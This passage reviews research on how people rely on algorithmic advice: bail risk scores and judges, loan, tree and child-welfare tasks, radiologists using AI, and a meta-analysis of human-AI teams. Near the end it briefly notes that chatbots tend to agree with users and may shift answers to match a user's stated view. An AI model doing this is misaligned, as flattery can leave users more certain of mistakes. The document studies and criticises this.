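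The actual average was 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Judges varied widely, however. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random.

This resembles Green and Chen's first experiment, in which most participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm but some did better. The explanation can't be entirely the same, though, because their participants had no information about a defendant's circumstances that could have justified an override. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used such information well. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health,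 substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges attached far more to demographic factors such as race.

The less successful judges also reacted strongly to uninformative events. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain people who appeared low-risk. They gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. The two groups didn't differ in experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

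The estimates depend on how the researchers extend the line to defendants who were not released. Several ways of drawing it gave similar results, as did a more cautious method that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then calculates bounds. The study covers only one city. Where the law lets judges consider aims other than preventing misconduct, an override that raises misconduct may still be justified.

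It also compares judges who have an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it can't show whether the judges would have done worse without one. Its findings are therefore compatible with those from Dane County. By being more lenient, a judge can make fewer mistakes than he would by following harsh recommendations and still choose the wrong people to release.

### When one case affects the next

Both analyses of the Dane County trial assume that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is doubtful when the same judge decides every case. A judge who sees a score for only half of her defendants may ignore it to treat everyone alike. If so, the trial underestimates how much the score would affect her decisions if she saw it every time.

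In their model, a judge has a default decision for each case. If the score recommends something else, she follows it with a certain probability, which they call her *responsiveness*. Earlier research had mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu describe three ways in which an experimenter's choices could change it:

| Model | What the judge has seen more of | Her responsiveness |
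|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | Cases with a score | Rises |
| Capacity constraint | "High risk" predictions | Falls |
| Low trust | Predictions that turned out wrong | Falls |

A simple version of the exposure model is:

responsiveness = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

Suppose b is 0.1 and a is 0.2. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail about 11 percentage points more often than the judge imposed it without the score. If the judge sees the score in half of his cases, his responsiveness is 0.2, and the model predicts that showing it will raise cash bail by 11 × 0.2, or 2.2 points. If he sees it in every case, his responsiveness is 0.3 and the predicted increase is 3.3 points. A trial that shows the score in half the cases would then underestimate the effect of full use by a third.

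The capacity model predicts the opposite error. A court may have limited places for supervised release or limited time for difficult cases, and a judge who receives many warnings may stop acting on them. Full use would produce more warnings than a half-and-half trial, so the trial would overestimate the effect. Low trust would also lead to an overestimate, but only if the judge finds out that predictions were wrong. Raji and Liu acknowledge that their formula doesn't apply when she learns the outcome too late, or never learns it because she detained the defendant. This is the case for most bail decisions, so the low-trust model fits online experiments with feedback better than it fits courts.

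Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu reply that the test couldn't have detected the problem. It compares the real order in which scores appeared with shuffled orders, but however the cases are shuffled, half of them still have a score. Once the judge has seen many cases, his responsiveness settles at a constant level. A trial in which that level never changes can't show what it would be if every case had a score.

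To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu divided the Dane County cases among imaginary judges and simulated their decisions 1,000 times under each model. In one comparison, either two judges each saw the score in half of their cases, or one saw it in every case and the other in none. In another, three judges saw it either in a third of their cases each, or in 60%, 30% and 10% of their cases respectively. Changing who saw the scores changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. In separate simulations, the effect was smaller when they lowered the cut-off for "high risk", which produced more warnings, and when the recommendations were less accurate.

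The simulations show what would follow if judges behaved as the models describe, but not whether they do, because the researchers wrote the behaviour into the program. The tenfold figure also needs caution, because the data include only 154 non-white women, and a large multiple of a very small effect may still be small.

A better design would randomise both judges and cases. The experimenter would first randomly assign judges to see the score in, say, none, half or all of their cases, and then randomly choose which cases show the score for judges in the middle group. Comparing decisions made with the score by judges who see it half the time and judges who always see it would test the exposure model directly. It would be hard to find enough judges. If their rates of cash bail differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a comparison of 20 judges who always see the score with 20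 who never do could reliably detect only a difference of about nine percentage points or more, however many cases each judge decided. Recording each judge's decisions for several months beforehand and analysing the change would remove much of this variation.

Dane County offers a cheaper test. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The share of cases with a score therefore rose from half to all. If the exposure model is right, decisions in scored cases should have moved closer to the recommendations after that date. The comparison would have to rely mainly on about the first ten weeks, before the pandemic disrupted the courts.

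### Tools that judges ignore

Participants in the online experiments can hardly miss the score on their screen, but a court can adopt a tool that almost nobody uses. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 officials in Pennsylvania, including 15 judges from five counties, about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and described it in terms such as "useless" and "a waste of time". An early analysis by the state's sentencing commission also found that it had no effect on sentences.

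To explain this, Pruss points to how the courts were organised. The tool suggests when to order a report on the defendant's background, not what sentence to give, and counties already had very different habits about ordering these reports. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool. An experimenter might call their behaviour algorithm aversion, but Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain it, because even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this tool.

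Years of public opposition had changed the tool as well. An earlier version showed the judge a detailed risk score. The final version shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" if he is in between. A judge who reads "Additional Information" can't tell from it whether the defendant is low-risk or high-risk, so she isn't rejecting a prediction if she ignores it.

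Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to be interviewed probably knew more about risk assessment than most. This makes their lack of interest in the tool more striking, but interviews can't show how often judges in general ignore it. The findings also concern a tool whose display was unusually uninformative. They only partly match Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, because judges there often departed from a recommendation that was clear.

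### Race and experiments with real judges

Green and Chen found that a score had more influence when it raised the estimated risk of a Black defendant. Fogliato and colleagues did not find this in Pennsylvania, but there are some parallels in court records. According to Pruss's review of earlier research, judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool therefore widened the racial gap in pretrial release, and it did not increase releases overall. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges who used a risk assessment at sentencing gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score.

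Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that because studies of this kind have no random assignment, researchers compare places that introduce a tool at different times, or defendants just above and just below a cut-off. These methods can show what changed when a tool was introduced. A gap between Black and white defendants with the same score is weaker evidence of the tool's effect, because judges may have treated them differently before the score existed. The Kentucky pattern could also arise without any judge responding to race, if judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendations more often than judges elsewhere.

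The design of the Dane County trial better rules out such explanations, and the trial found no effect on racial fairness. But it involved very few decision-makers, and the early analysis of race compared only white and non-white men. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a score could widen the gap in one court and leave it unchanged in another.

Vignette experiments with judges can separate some of these possibilities. The researcher gives many judges the same hypothetical case, but randomly varies one fact about the defendant and whether the case includes a risk score. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) examined poverty, which the usual online profiles leave out. Because the case is otherwise the same for every judge, differences between counties or between real defendants can't explain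 the result.

A judge in a vignette experiment hears no lawyers, sends nobody to jail and risks no blame. Vignettes can therefore show whether professional experience changes how people read a score, but not how accountability or private information does. These experiments also need many judges. If 200 judges each decide one case, half of them with a score, and about half choose prison, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of around 20 percentage points or more in how often the two groups choose prison. Kennedy and colleagues' survey of professionals included too few judges to detect even a difference that large.

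### How the laboratory findings compare

The court evidence comes from different tools, places and kinds of decision, so "supported" in the table means that at least one study of real judges has results in the same direction as the experiments.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People move only part of the way to the advice | The Dane County printout removed about 19% of disagreements, and judges in Angelova and colleagues' city often overrode the algorithm | Supported |
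| A score makes people's predictions more accurate | The judge in Dane County never stated a prediction, and his decisions did not measurably improve | Untested for predictions, unsupported for decisions |
| Most people with a score do worse than the score alone | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate | Supported in one city |
| People can't tell when the advice is wrong | Nearly 70% of judges overrode no better than at random, but 10% beat the algorithm | Supported for most judges, contradicted for a few |
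| A score has more influence when it counts against Black defendants | A similar pattern in Kentucky, no effect on racial fairness in Dane County | Mixed |
| Seeing a score makes people give risk more weight | Decisions in Dane County followed the score more closely, but nobody measured the risk that the judge perceived | Untested |
| Answering before seeing the score increases its influence | No trial has varied when judges see it | Untested |

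The untested findings concern how judges think before they decide, which court records don't show. An experimenter could test the effect of timing in a working court by giving the judge the printout at the start of some hearings and after a provisional decision in others. To measure perceived risk, the experimenter would have to ask some judges to estimate it as a percentage, and asking might change how they decide.

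## Testing whether the findings hold outside criminal justice

Banks, hospitals and child protection agencies also show their staff a score and let them decide. Similar experiments in these fields are weak evidence on whether the bail findings apply there, because they usually differ from the bail experiments in participants, payment and measures as well as subject, and nobody can tell which difference matters. Running the same experiment in two settings can give a clearer answer.

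### Bail and loans in one experiment

Green and Chen tested a setting outside criminal justice in March 2019, for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to bail cases or loans. After exclusions, the data covered 1,156 people who estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 who estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases from a pool of 300, with the same answer scale and kind of bonus as in Green and Chen's first experiment. The loans came from Lending Club. For each loan, participants saw the seven facts the loan model used, such as income, credit score and interest rate. The models' AUCs were 0.66 for bail and 0.71 for loans.

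Within each setting, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

| Condition | Average Brier score, bail | Average Brier score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score already filled in as the answer | No significant difference from profile and score | No significant difference from profile and score |
| First answer, then score, then final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
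| Score with the factors that raised or lowered it | No significant difference from profile and score | No significant difference from profile and score |
| Score, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *Algorithm alone* | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| *Always answering 30%* | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The score made participants more accurate in both settings, but they remained less accurate than the algorithm. The plain score closed 46% of the gap between unaided participants and the algorithm for bail and 68% for loans. But participants who saw it did no better than someone who always answered 30%, as in the first experiment.

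The sequential design produced the best average for both bail and loans, but most of the improvement already appeared in the first answers. These averaged 0.772 for bail and 0.799 for loans, well above the averages for people who never saw the algorithm. Participants had apparently learned from earlier scores what a typical risk looks like. This raises the same doubt about first answers as von Felten and colleagues' diagnosis experiment.

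The sequential design's advantage over showing the score immediately is less certain. The p-values were 0.041 for bail and 0.019 for loans, but the effect sizes imply that Green and Chen treated all predictions as independent. With 40 predictions per person, a within-person correlation of only 0.05 would make both differences non-significant.

Feedback made predictions worse in both settings. After learning the first outcome, many participants moved towards answers of 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess what happened instead of estimating a risk. In bail cases, 42.9% of their first predictions matched the score, compared with an average of 26.4% afterwards. Lin and colleagues found that feedback improved accuracy, especially for violent re-arrest, but they converted estimates to yes-or-no answers at 50%. Lowering an estimate from 20% to 0% doesn't change accuracy on that measure, but it makes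 the Brier score much worse if the event happens.

Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment could not judge how accurate the algorithm had been, perhaps because they never learned any outcomes. The second experiment tested this explanation with a feedback condition, in which participants learned all 40 outcomes. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were still not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases, for either bail or loans.

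Other results did not carry over from bail to loans. When participants saw an explanation with the score, they relied more on the algorithm's better predictions in the loan setting but less in the bail setting. Both results are weak evidence of participants' skill, because Green and Chen graded each prediction by the actual outcome, which participants may have had no way to foresee.

The experiment also cannot show whether racial differences in influence extend to loans, because the loan data did not record race. Green and Chen's two-page summary of both experiments, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), reports racial bias "across all settings and treatments", which goes further than their data allow. In bail cases where the score was above the control group's average, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants if participants saw it immediately.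 In the sequential design, the gap was only 0.07. This might help explain why Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in their sequential group. But Green and Chen used a different formula in the sequential design, measuring influence from each participant's own first answer, and this may account for some of the reduction.

The agreement between bail and loans is limited evidence that the findings hold across settings, because the two tasks are so similar. In both, laypeople estimate the chance of a future event from a few facts, with base rates of 32% and 26% and a moderately accurate model. Participants had almost no relevant information that the model lacked. The experiment shows that changing the subject from crime to credit made little difference when nearly everything else stayed the same. Green and Chen did find a difference between the settings in their later experiment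 on government loan decisions.

### Predicting re-offending and identifying trees

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used two tasks with less in common. They asked 782 people whether defendants would re-offend within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about re-offending than about trees. Everyone in the main experiment judged 32 cases in a sequential design, with a model's prediction as advice.

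One group in each task saw no explanation. The others saw one of four kinds:

- how important each fact was to the model in general
- how much each fact contributed to the prediction in this case
- similar past cases
- what would have to be different for the prediction to change

Wang and Yin examined whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when its predictions were uncertain, and follow them only when they should. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, so a designer can't assume an explanation that works for predicting re-offending will work elsewhere.

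They relate the difference to how much people know about each subject. But people reported their own knowledge, and those who feel they know about crime still predict re-offending poorly. The tasks also differ in other ways. A visitor could check what kind of trees are in a forest, while the defendant's next two years have not happened yet. Misjudging a defendant can also do someone an injustice, while misidentifying a forest does not. The comparison shows that the task matters, but not which of these features is responsible.

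People's ability to recognise wrong advice also seems to vary. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) used several real datasets. Its participants were "somewhat able" to tell when the AI was right, and explanations didn't significantly change this.

### Child welfare workers with wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

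The tool studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) sometimes showed the wrong score because of a technical fault. Causing such errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards and analysed 11,802 reports on which the workers had a choice.

Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but they chose different ones. Of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% after. Workers did not always follow the label. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried it, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports displayed with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was mistakenly low and around 30% of the others.

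These choices often proved sound. After investigating families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose score was an underestimate, compared with 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can often override a wrong score, but a worker could produce this pattern without ever noticing an error. Suppose she averages the displayed score with her own reading of the file. Two reports both show 13, but the second should show 18. If she reads the files correctly, as 13 and 18, her averages are 13 and 15.5. She treats the second family as higher risk because of what she read in the file, even if she never suspects that the displayed score is wrong.

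Either way, the workers partly protected against the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the administrative records, which had correct values for some of the facts the tool had got wrong. They had also done the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

The Pennsylvania participants who predicted re-arrest had no second source of information, so their failure to improve on a score doesn't contradict this result. Race also appeared to matter less than in Green and Chen's experiments. Once the tool was in use, the overall investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the rate rose for both groups.

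The study is retrospective, and the fault did not affect reports at random. For example, families with long public records had more data for the tool to get wrong, and they may also have differed from other families in ways that workers could hear on the phone.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, directly tested the value of a second source of information. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists each assessed chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions, with or without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had been trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. Because medical records rarely establish a chest patient's true diagnosis, the researchers measured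 accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, and they became more accurate when it was very confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

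Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own even though both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose pneumonia has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's would each, alone, raise the odds to 3 to 1. If the readings were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If both depend entirely on the same shadow, the AI adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%. In that second case, a radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI's evidence half weight arrives at odds of 3 × √3 to 1, or 84%, which is higher than the correct 75% even though she underweighted the AI.

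According to the researchers' model, underweighting alone can't make advice harmful, but ignoring the overlap can. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment made a similar mistake when they raised a score because of convictions it already included. This problem may therefore generalize better than the size of any one influence figure.

The researchers calculate that if these mistakes persist, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. One of the researchers, Rajpurkar, makes a similar proposal with the physician Eric Topol in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published by the Radiological Society of North America.

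*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how reliance develops over years of use, which a single experiment can't show. It followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

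The falling rejection rate may mean that experience made radiologists more willing to follow the AI. It could also reflect changes in the software, the patients or the workload, since the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. The study records agreement but not what each radiologist would have concluded alone. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative findings, but if few of the patients had an embolism, most radiologists would probably have reached the same conclusion without the AI.

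### Serious mistakes and high stakes

People might tolerate an algorithm's mistakes when little is at stake but not when lives are. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 364 people recruited through Prolific. Participants played either a military operator looking for security threats or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and the researchers randomly varied how serious this mistake was and when it occurred. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

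Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last. Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual military groups but none between social media groups, and concluded that high stakes made people less forgiving.

The data only weakly support that conclusion. The setting had no significant effect overall, and a difference can be significant in one setting but not the other even if it is equally large in both. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, chance could easily produce that pattern. The reported effect size for severity, 0.04, also looks too high, since the published test statistic implies about 0.01.

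The timing result has better support. It differs from the finding in the bail experiments, where the order of errors did not affect reliance. Participants could see for themselves that the last image was harmless, and they rated the AI immediately afterwards. But Freel and colleagues measured only stated trust, so the results don't show whether anyone would have stopped following the AI.

### Combining results from 106 experiments

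*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different measures, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

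| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
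| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The first two rows match the pattern in Green and Chen's experiments. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) had already noted that people working with AI seldom beat the AI alone at predicting re-offending, spotting fake reviews or predicting low blood oxygen. The meta-analysis supports this with much broader evidence, but its results vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

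The type of task made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together, but the evidence on creative tasks comes from only 34 results, and their average gain is not clearly above zero. Risk assessment is a decision task, and on those tasks people combined with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations, displayed confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference.

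The last two rows are the most informative about transfer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying bird images, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both tasks would have left plenty of room for people with the AI to do better than the AI alone. But someone who is right on 55% of reviews is close to guessing, and has little basis for deciding whether to trust the AI when it disagrees with her.

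Comparing combinations with the better of people alone and AI alone is also slightly biased against combinations. Suppose people and AI each have a true accuracy of 70%, but each measured figure has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The higher of the two figures will average 71.7%, so a combination that is also right 70% of the time will seem to do worse. This bias is too small to explain the large losses where AI was better, and the gains where people were better are more convincing because they appeared despite it.

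The data predate most experiments with chatbots. Later research has moved from average results towards the conditions under which humans and AI complement each other. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives such conditions mathematically and compares them with seven clinical studies. In all seven, experts answered before seeing the AI's advice.

### Features that decide whether a finding transfers

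A field's name is a poor guide to whether a finding will apply there. It is more useful to compare the features of the task:

| Feature | Online bail experiment | Loan officer | Radiologist | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Low | Low to moderate | Higher, but experts disagree | From settled facts to questions with no right answer |
| Base rate | Often 30–48% | Depends on the lender | Low for many diseases | Often undefined |
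| Can the user check the advice? | No | Partly, from documents | Partly, on the image | Sometimes, by looking it up |
| Private information | Little or none | Interviews and documents | Clinical history | Whatever the user hasn't told the chatbot |
| Expertise | None | Professional | Professional | Varies |
| Cost of a mistake | A few cents | A bad loan or an unfair refusal | A missed disease or needless treatment | From nothing to serious harm |
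| Feedback | None or immediate | Late, and only for approved loans | Irregular | Irregular |
| Form of advice | Number or label | Number, grade or rule | Probability or flag | Free text |

Whether people can reject bad advice depends most on how predictable the outcome is and whether they can check the advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where the answer already exists, from prognostic tasks, where it depends on future events. They note that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used prognostic ones, which may partly explain why the two literatures disagree. Findings from one kind of task shouldn't be extended to the other, whether that means applying people's failure to recognise bad risk scores to X-rays or their success with bird images to bail decisions.

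Having information that the algorithm lacks can justify departing from its advice, as when a call worker has heard a frightened child on the phone. The base rate affects agreement and accuracy more than it affects reliance, so the radiologists' 97% agreement on negative findings is hard to interpret.

Expertise seems to matter mainly because it affects how accurate people are compared with the AI. The meta-analysis found no significant effect of participant type, but a large effect of whether people or the AI did better alone. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists were experts and still combined information badly. Experts may behave like the bird watchers when the AI is less accurate than they are, and like the people reading hotel reviews when it is more accurate.

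The evidence on moral weight is poor. Freel and colleagues only asked participants to imagine different stakes, whereas real stakes also make people accountable, which can increase or reduce their reliance on a recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but Albright's study of bail judges suggests that fear of blame can make a recommendation more attractive. Findings on feedback are also hard to generalise, since immediate feedback lowered online participants' Brier scores, while years of use coincided with greater acceptance among radiologists.

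### Applying them to "people move half-way to the score"

This summary of the criminal justice experiments is rough because the influence figures behind it, 0.61 and 37%, come from different formulas. Whether it applies outside criminal justice depends on who uses the risk assessment.

A loan officer's task resembles the experiments closely enough that her estimate of the risk will probably move part of the way to the score. The fraction could be smaller than a half if she has met the applicant, or larger if her bank makes her justify every departure from the score in writing. The fraction alone doesn't determine whether she approves the loan. Suppose the bank earns $2,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $8,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default risk of 2,000/10,000, or 20%. If her own estimate is 10% and the score is 26%, moving halfway takes her to 18%, so she still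 approves the loan, whereas she would reject it if she adopted the score.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment directly supports the idea that radiologists move partway toward an AI's assessment, but a fixed fraction would describe their behavior poorly and would be even worse as a recommendation. How far a radiologist should move depends on the AI's confidence and how much its evidence overlaps with hers. If the AI flags a faint shadow that she missed, she can look again and may adopt its finding completely. If it labels a medical device as disease, she can dismiss the finding. Averaging full adoption (1) and dismissal (0) gives 0.5, although she didn't move halfway in either case. The hospital study also suggests that a fraction measured in her first month may be out of date by her second year.

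The formula for influence usually can't be applied to people who use chatbots. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. It replies with four paragraphs that contain two correct claims and one false one. She accepts one correct claim and the false one, asks a follow-up question and writes to the landlord. The reply gives her no score to move towards, and there is no single moment at which she accepts or rejects the advice.

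Ibrahim and colleagues explain that agreement and switch fractions fail here for the same reasons. The few studies of reliance on language models that they discuss avoid the problem by asking people whether factual statements are true or false, which again requires only a yes-or-no answer. Their results may apply to someone checking a fact, but not to the tenant's conversation.

A chatbot's advice may also depend on the user's first opinion. A risk score is the same whatever the participant thinks, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to agree with their users. If the tenant says at the start that she is sure the landlord is wrong, the chatbot may adjust its answer to agree with her. An experimenter who measured only whether she changed her mind would conclude that the chatbot had no influence, although it may have made her more certain of a mistake.

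Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text users keep, how close their final text is in meaning to the chatbot's, and whether they check its sources. Each measure has a weakness. The tenant could rewrite every sentence and still repeat the false claim, or she could write something similar to the chatbot's text because she already agreed with it. They also suggest judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals, and would say that users who follow the advice and fail have over-relied on it. But the tenant may follow sound legal advice and lose her case because a witness doesn't turn up.

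A more direct approach is to plant a known error in the chatbot's answer and look for it in what users write afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues include such controlled studies among their proposals. The study would need a control group without the chatbot, because some people would make the same mistake on their own. If the false claim appears in 20% of letters from the control group and 50% of letters from chatbot users, the chatbot's answer raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with a correct claim would show whether users accept true statements more readily than false ones.
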